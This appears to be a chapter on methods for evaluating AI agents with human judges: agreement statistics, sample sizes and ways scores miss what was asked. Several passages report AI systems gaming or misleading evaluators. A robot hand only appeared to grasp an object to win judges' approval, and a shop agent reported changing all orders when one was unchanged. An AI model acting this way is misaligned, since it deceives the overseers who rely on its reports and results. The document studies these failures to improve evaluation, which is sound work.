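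Some of this is noise, not a difference in viewpoint. The observers barely agreed with each other on the overall rating, scoring 0.11 where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If the study averaged the three observers' ratings, this noise would limit the correlation with participants' ratings to roughly 0.5, even if observers in general saw the conversations exactly as participants did. More observers would probably have done better. GPT-4, with detailed instructions, reached 0.58, so it is possible to predict a participant's rating without taking part.

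The observers' average scores for the chatbots were more reliable. They had a correlation of 0.97 with the participants' averages, but the rank correlation was only 0.61. This is probably because one chatbot's average was far from the others, which gives a high correlation even if the rest are in the wrong order. The high correlation would therefore be of little help to a developer choosing between two similar chatbots.

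Lee and colleagues found a sharper disagreement in a task where people edited model-written summaries. People changed TextDavinci's summaries the least, by about 12 words, and TextBabbage's the most, by about 16. Yet observers judged 89 percent of TextBabbage's summaries consistent with the original document, compared with 65 percent of TextDavinci's. TextBabbage copied much longer passages from the document, which kept its summaries accurate but apparently made them a worse starting point for editing. Lee and colleagues did not ask the observers which summary they would rather edit, so some of the disagreement arises because the two measures capture different things.

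Participants know better than anyone what they asked for, but they too can misjudge whether they got it. In the crossword task, people rated TextDavinci more helpful than the other models on all five puzzles, but they filled in significantly more correct letters with it on only one and did worse with it on another. The models sometimes gave fluent but false answers. When asked who had won the 2018 World Cup, one model answered that the United States had.

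Much of this should matter less in the Playhouse, where both the setter and an observer can usually see whether the duck is on the shelf. Single verdicts in the Playroom matched the majority about 88 percent of the time, much better agreement than in the chatbot study. The gap between participants and observers is likely to grow as requests depend more on taste or on things the person hasn't said, such as "make this room nicer for my mother".

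### How many episodes a comparison needs

Suppose one agent succeeds 60 percent of the time and another 65 percent, and each faces its own random set of requests. Researchers usually want at most a 5 percent chance of declaring a difference when there is none (5 percent significance), and an 80 percent chance of detecting a real one (80 percent power). The number of episodes needed for each agent is then about

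n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the success rates and 7.85 follows from the two percentages. This gives

7.85 × (0.24 + 0.2275) / 0.05² ≈ 1,470

With shared scenarios, the ones that both agents pass or both fail say nothing about which is better. Only the others count. If d is the share of scenarios on which exactly one agent succeeds, the number needed is

n = 7.85 × [d − (p₁ − p₂)²] / (p₁ − p₂)²

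| Share on which outcomes differ | Only the better agent succeeds | Only the other agent succeeds | Scenarios needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 47% | 26% | 21% | 1,470 |
| 30% | 17.5% | 12.5% | 930 |
| 15% | 10% | 5% | 460 |

When the two agents' outcomes differ on 15 percent of scenarios, sharing scenarios cuts the work by more than two-thirds. At 47 percent it saves nothing, because that is the rate expected if one agent's success on a scenario were unrelated to the other's. The saving therefore depends on some scenarios being hard for both agents and others easy for both. It also depends on each agent being fairly consistent, since an agent that passes a scenario on one attempt and fails it on the next adds disagreements by chance.

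If each verdict has a 10 percent chance of being wrong, the number of scenarios needed rises from 460 to about 1,350. This is because two successful attempts will receive different verdicts 18 percent of the time, and the measured gap between the agents will shrink from 5 points to 4. Using the majority verdict of three judges would reduce the number of scenarios to about 650, assuming that their mistakes are independent, but would require nearly 2,000 verdicts per agent instead of 1,350. Extra judges are therefore useful when scenarios are scarce. When the judges' time is the main constraint, it is better to use more scenarios with one judge each.

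The original Standardised Test Suite had only 160 scenarios, so it could easily miss small improvements. If two agents each always pass or always fail a given scenario, and their outcomes differ on 15 percent of scenarios, the suite can reliably detect only gaps of about 8 percentage points or more. This limit applies even with perfect judges.

Live play has a different independence problem because many requests come from the same setters, as in DeepMind's live evaluations, which covered about 7,700 requests per agent. Suppose each setter makes 50 requests, and verdicts from the same setter have a correlation of just 0.02. The number of requests needed then rises by a factor of 1 + 49 × 0.02, or about two. Having every setter test both agents equally often removes much of this effect, because a generous setter is then generous to both. Collecting more episodes doesn't correct for setters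 who go easier on the weaker agent.

### Choosing a method

A developer who wants to know whether a recent change improved an agent should use recordings from fixed starting points, because the differences are likely to be small and the developer will need to repeat the test often. Observers rating recordings are also good enough when anyone can see whether the agent succeeded, as with most of SIMA's short instructions.

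BASALT's waterfall task also suits rating from recordings, but for another reason. The organisers wrote one request for everyone, so observers don't have to guess a particular person's private wishes. The judges do need to resemble the people the waterfall is meant to please, and having several judges per video is useful because it shows how much tastes differ.

The person who made a request should judge whether an agent did what they wanted. Researchers should also check any part of the result that has a right answer, as Lee and colleagues did with the crosswords. The person doesn't always have to interact with the agents live. They could look round a simulated room and write a request before software chose which agents would attempt it. Each agent would start from the same saved moment, and the person would then watch the recordings in random order without knowing which agent was which.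 They could not make the request easier for a weak agent, and they would still know what they had meant by it. However, they could not answer an agent's questions or correct its mistakes as it worked.

The only good way to test an agent that is supposed to work with someone for half an hour is to have people work with it live for that long. Each participant should try every agent, in random order, for long enough to learn how it behaves, on tasks the researchers chose in advance. Besides asking whether the agent succeeded, the researchers should record how often participants had to repeat or correct themselves, and ask them whether they would choose to work with the agent again.

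## How a human score can miss what was asked

A well-designed evaluation can still go wrong if the judges miss a fault or answer a different question from the one the researchers meant to ask.

### Judges score what they can see

Christiano and colleagues trained agents on people's comparisons of short clips. In one task, a simulated robot hand had to grasp an object. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the hand learned to move between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to be grasping it. Judges saw a flat image with little information about depth, so they could easily mistake this for a real grasp and reward it. The researchers solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene to help judges estimate depth. But they had to notice the problem first, and extra judges watching the same clips would probably have made the same mistake.

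People also miss faults they have the means to find. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, had 36 people complete Python programming tasks with a coding agent. In some tasks, the agent's code contained a planted defect that the supplied checks did not catch. Participants could read the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent, and the instructions warned them that the checks covered only basic functions. They still handed over 43 of the 71 defective programs without fixing the defect. In 34 of those 43 cases, they rated their confidence that the program met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5.

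In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did more than run the supplied checks on the code, but they often tested the wrong thing. One program was supposed to keep a running total of a member's charges, but it ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example would not necessarily reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should then be zero. In five cases, participants produced evidence of the defect but did not recognise it.

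The failure rate depends heavily on which defects the researchers planted. Participants fixed 8 percent of the defects in one task and 75 percent in another. The study is therefore better evidence of how people come to accept faulty work than of how often they do. Judges of recorded Minecraft episodes have fewer ways to check the work than these participants did, since they can't walk into a house to see whether it has a floor.

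Feedback may help participants catch hidden defects. After seeing the results of their first three tasks, they fixed 51 percent of the hidden defects in the next three, up from 28 percent. They checked about as often as before, but their tests were better targeted. Some of the improvement may have come from practice. The benefit of seeing the agent fail may also be brief. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects immediately after a task with an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Those 11 cases came from just six people, so the difference is only suggestive. Still, benchmark organisers could easily include known failures throughout the judging and tell judges when they have missed one.

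Another remedy is to give judges a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, asked 12 people to judge answers from a web-browsing agent. Participants recognised 65 percent of the wrong answers with the checklist and 39 percent with a flowchart of the agent's steps. Those who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process looked reasonable.

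The tasks differed between the two conditions, so the checklist condition may have had easier ones. The researchers also built the checklist into a new interface and tested it with 12 people, who found errors faster but were not meaningfully more accurate. When these participants missed an error, they were more confident in the agent than people using the old interface.

### A comparison rewards the less bad attempt

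Suppose two agents attempt BASALT's house task. One tears down a neighbour's house and builds an attractive one in its place, while the other stands still until time runs out. Both have failed, the first because the task forbids harming the village and the second because it built nothing. A judge asked which did better will probably choose the first, and TrueSkill will count this the same as a win for an agent that built on empty ground.

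The table adds a third agent, which builds a plain house without damaging anything. The values are invented, and the two judges differ only in how much they mind the damage.

| | Demolishes and builds | Builds a plain house | Does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of the new house | 10 | 6 | 0 |
| Total for a judge who subtracts 2 for the damage | 8 | 6 | 0 |
| Total for a judge who subtracts 7 for the damage | 3 | 6 | 0 |

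Both judges prefer the demolisher to the agent that does nothing, so this comparison can't show how much either judge minds the damage. They disagree only when the demolisher faces the careful builder. In a competition with one careful builder and eight idle agents, the demolisher would win at least eight of its nine matches with either judge. Comparisons with idle agents alone would not teach a reward model that demolition is bad, since any penalty below 10 fits the verdicts.

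The separate questions BASALT asked in 2022 would show that the demolisher built the better house but did more harm, which can't be seen in the overall verdict. They still wouldn't show how much the judge minded the damage. To find out, organisers could compare the demolisher with careful builders, or ask whether each attempt would have been acceptable on its own, since a judge can prefer one attempt while rejecting both.

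### Moving like a person

A judge may also be impressed by how an agent moves, and studies of navigation in video games show that this can vary separately from skill. Devlin, Georgescu and colleagues (2021), in *Navigation Turing Test (NTT)*, trained two agents that could reliably reach a marked place in a large 3D game. Sixty people then watched pairs of videos and chose the one more likely to show a human player. They still correctly picked the human 84 percent of the time against one agent and 77 percent against the other.

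Milani, Juliani and colleagues (2023), in *Navigates Like Me*, then trained an agent to avoid the behaviours that seemed to show judges that the earlier agents weren't human. They penalised sudden camera turns, collisions with walls and slow movement, and let the agent turn by smaller angles. The new agent and the two old ones all took about 12 seconds to reach the goal. The median judge correctly identified the human 83 percent of the time against each old agent, but only 50 percent of the time against the new one, which is no better than guessing.

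A less skilled agent can seem more human. In *Hierarchical Control in Multi-Agent Games* (2026), 15 people played against three kinds of AI team and chose the most human-like. Five chose a team that won 1.1 percent of its games, and only one chose a team that won 13.3 percent. The team chosen most often also won the most games, 25.6 percent, so skill and human-likeness sometimes go together. With so few participants, the exact order means little.

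These studies show that an agent can seem more human without being better at the task, but they don't show that judges then score it higher on the task. BASALT provides some evidence that they do. One judge in 2022 gave bot-like behaviour as a reason for an overall verdict, although the form had a separate question about human-likeness. In the KAIROS team's study, rankings for quality and human-likeness were nearly the same. A direct test would be to show people the three navigation agents and ask which completed the task best. Since the agents are equally fast, a strong preference for the smoothest one would suggest that judges were rewarding its style.

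### What disagreement between judges means

Judges will sometimes agree by chance, particularly if most attempts fail. Krippendorff's alpha is a measure of agreement that corrects for this:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

It is 1 if judges always agree and about 0 if they agree no more often than chance would produce. Suppose two judges decide whether each of ten attempts produced a house, and disagree about two of them. The observed disagreement is 0.2. To find the disagreement expected by chance, imagine putting all 20 verdicts in a bag and drawing two at random. If the bag contains 10 passes and 10 fails, the chance that the two verdicts differ is

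2 × 10 × 10 / (20 × 19) = 0.53

so α is 1 − 0.2/0.53 = 0.62. The table compares this with two cases in which more of the attempts fail.

| Both pass | Both fail | Disagree | Raw agreement | Disagreement expected by chance | α |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 80% | 0.53 | 0.62 |
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 80% | 0.34 | 0.41 |
| 0 | 8 | 2 | 80% | 0.19 | −0.06 |

In the last row, the judges agree on 80 percent of the attempts but never on a success. Their verdicts show that they both mark most attempts as failures, but give no sign that they can recognise the same houses. Alpha also works with more than two judges and with missing verdicts, so it suits crowd judging, in which each person sees only some of the videos, as long as some videos have two or more judges.

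A low alpha doesn't show why judges disagree. Suppose the ten attempts include four houses in the village's style, three in another style and three failures to build anything. Two judges accept any house, and the other two accept only those in the village's style. Each pair agrees perfectly, but alpha for all four judges is 0.61. That is almost the same as in the first row of the table, where the two disagreements might have been careless slips. Here the disagreements come from different interpretations of the task, not mistakes, and averaging the verdicts would hide that.

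Showing judges some of the same videos again later can help separate the two causes. Careless judges will often contradict themselves, while judges with a different standard will usually give the same verdict. Judges' written reasons also help. Milani, Juliani and colleagues had two people sort these reasons into categories, then discuss their disagreements and correct any mistakes. The remaining disagreements came from ambiguous answers, so the researchers chose between the two people's labels at random. Agreement averaged 0.84 on Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement between two people.

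The main question was which video "navigates more like a human would in the real world", and the judges' reasons also showed that they had understood it in two ways. One judge objected that a real person would be badly hurt by jumping down so far. Another thought that briefly bumping into a wall was typical of a distracted player. In a sample of 53 reasons, 11 were clearly about how people control a game, 2 were about how people move in real life, and the other 40 were unclear. The researchers recommend asking both questions so that judges notice the difference. Adding more judges would have made the average score more precise, but it would still have combined answers to two different questions. IGLU's annotators had a similar problem when they disagreed about whether a building instruction was clear.

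Judges' standards may also shift with the other videos they watch. In the study by Devlin and colleagues, two groups of 30 people judged which of the same two agents was more human-like. The group that also saw the first agent compared with human players chose that agent 78 percent of the time. The other group, which saw the second agent compared with human players, chose the first 62 percent of the time. The researchers suggest that the other videos may have influenced the judges. Giving every judge the same mix of videos in random order would at least make the comparison fairer.

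### Whose intent counts

One person may write a task, another may judge the result, and a third may be the one who wants it. Suppose 60 percent of people like tall waterfalls and 40 percent like gentle ones. An agent that always builds tall ones would do well in a competition with judges drawn from this group, but it would disappoint four in ten users. An agent that first asked which kind the person wanted could please both groups.

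People with the same written request can want different things. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues gave 12 people a request to work out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes instead of daily tickets. Ticket prices varied by day. Of the three people who noticed, one wanted to use the average price, another the highest and the third the weekend price. Another request was for all the tuna appetisers on a recipe site. One participant noticed that the agent had found only five of the six but thought this was probably good enough. A judge who followed the written request would have marked the attempt as a failure.

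People also change their minds as they see what is possible. For example, several participants added dishes to a food order after seeing the menu. The researchers adjusted their scoring to follow such changes. A judge who knew only the original request might have marked the agent down for doing what the person now wanted.

Someone working with an agent may also care about more than the result. In *Human-AI Collaboration* (2025), people generally liked agents less the more the agents' performance differed from their own. Some people may want a partner that leaves them something useful to do. *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (2025) therefore uses more than the team's score to predict which partners people will like in Hanabi, a cooperative card game.

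Whose judgement counts also matters for regulation. Shah and colleagues suggest that legislators who can't define a property such as fairness could require developers to train AI systems to match a reasonable person's idea of it. But when discussing users' well-being, they acknowledge that people may reasonably disagree, and that training on human feedback can match only some particular person's view. Collecting more feedback doesn't determine whose view to use.

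### Is human judgement still the standard?

Choosing a software judge by how often it agrees with people can favour one that copies their mistakes over one that is always right. Suppose people judge 100 programs, half of them defective, and pass all 50 sound programs and 30 of the defective ones. A software judge that is always right would agree with them 70 percent of the time, while one that copied their mistakes would agree 100 percent of the time. This is a difficulty for the argument that human judgement, however flawed, remains the standard for fuzzy tasks because researchers check every other score against it.

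*GAUGE* (2026) gives examples of people approving work that is demonstrably wrong. In one, a simulated customer asked a shop's agent to change all pending T-shirt orders. The agent reported that it had done so, but one order was unchanged. A human panel still rated the conversation 5.5 out of 7 for satisfaction. In another, a person gave an AI tutor 10 out of 10 although the tutor stated an answer of 165 and its own working implied 330. These are selected cases, so they don't show how common such mistakes are.

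The reply is more convincing if the standard is what people would say after seeing the relevant facts. Most people on the panel would presumably lower their rating if they saw the unchanged order. The order record is then evidence of what an informed judge would say, so using it doesn't replace human judgement. For questions like whether a waterfall is beautiful, though, the judgement of someone who has seen enough is itself the standard. If the person who asked for the waterfall has seen it from every side and still likes it, no program could show that they are wrong.

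Even experts do not always give an informed judgement. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed a software judge's ratings of teaching videos after the researchers had deliberately made some of the ratings wrong. The experts caught 44 percent of these errors and objected to 10 percent of the correct ratings. They may have missed some errors because they assumed the software was right when they were unsure. People who check a software judge should therefore record their own verdict before they see the software's.
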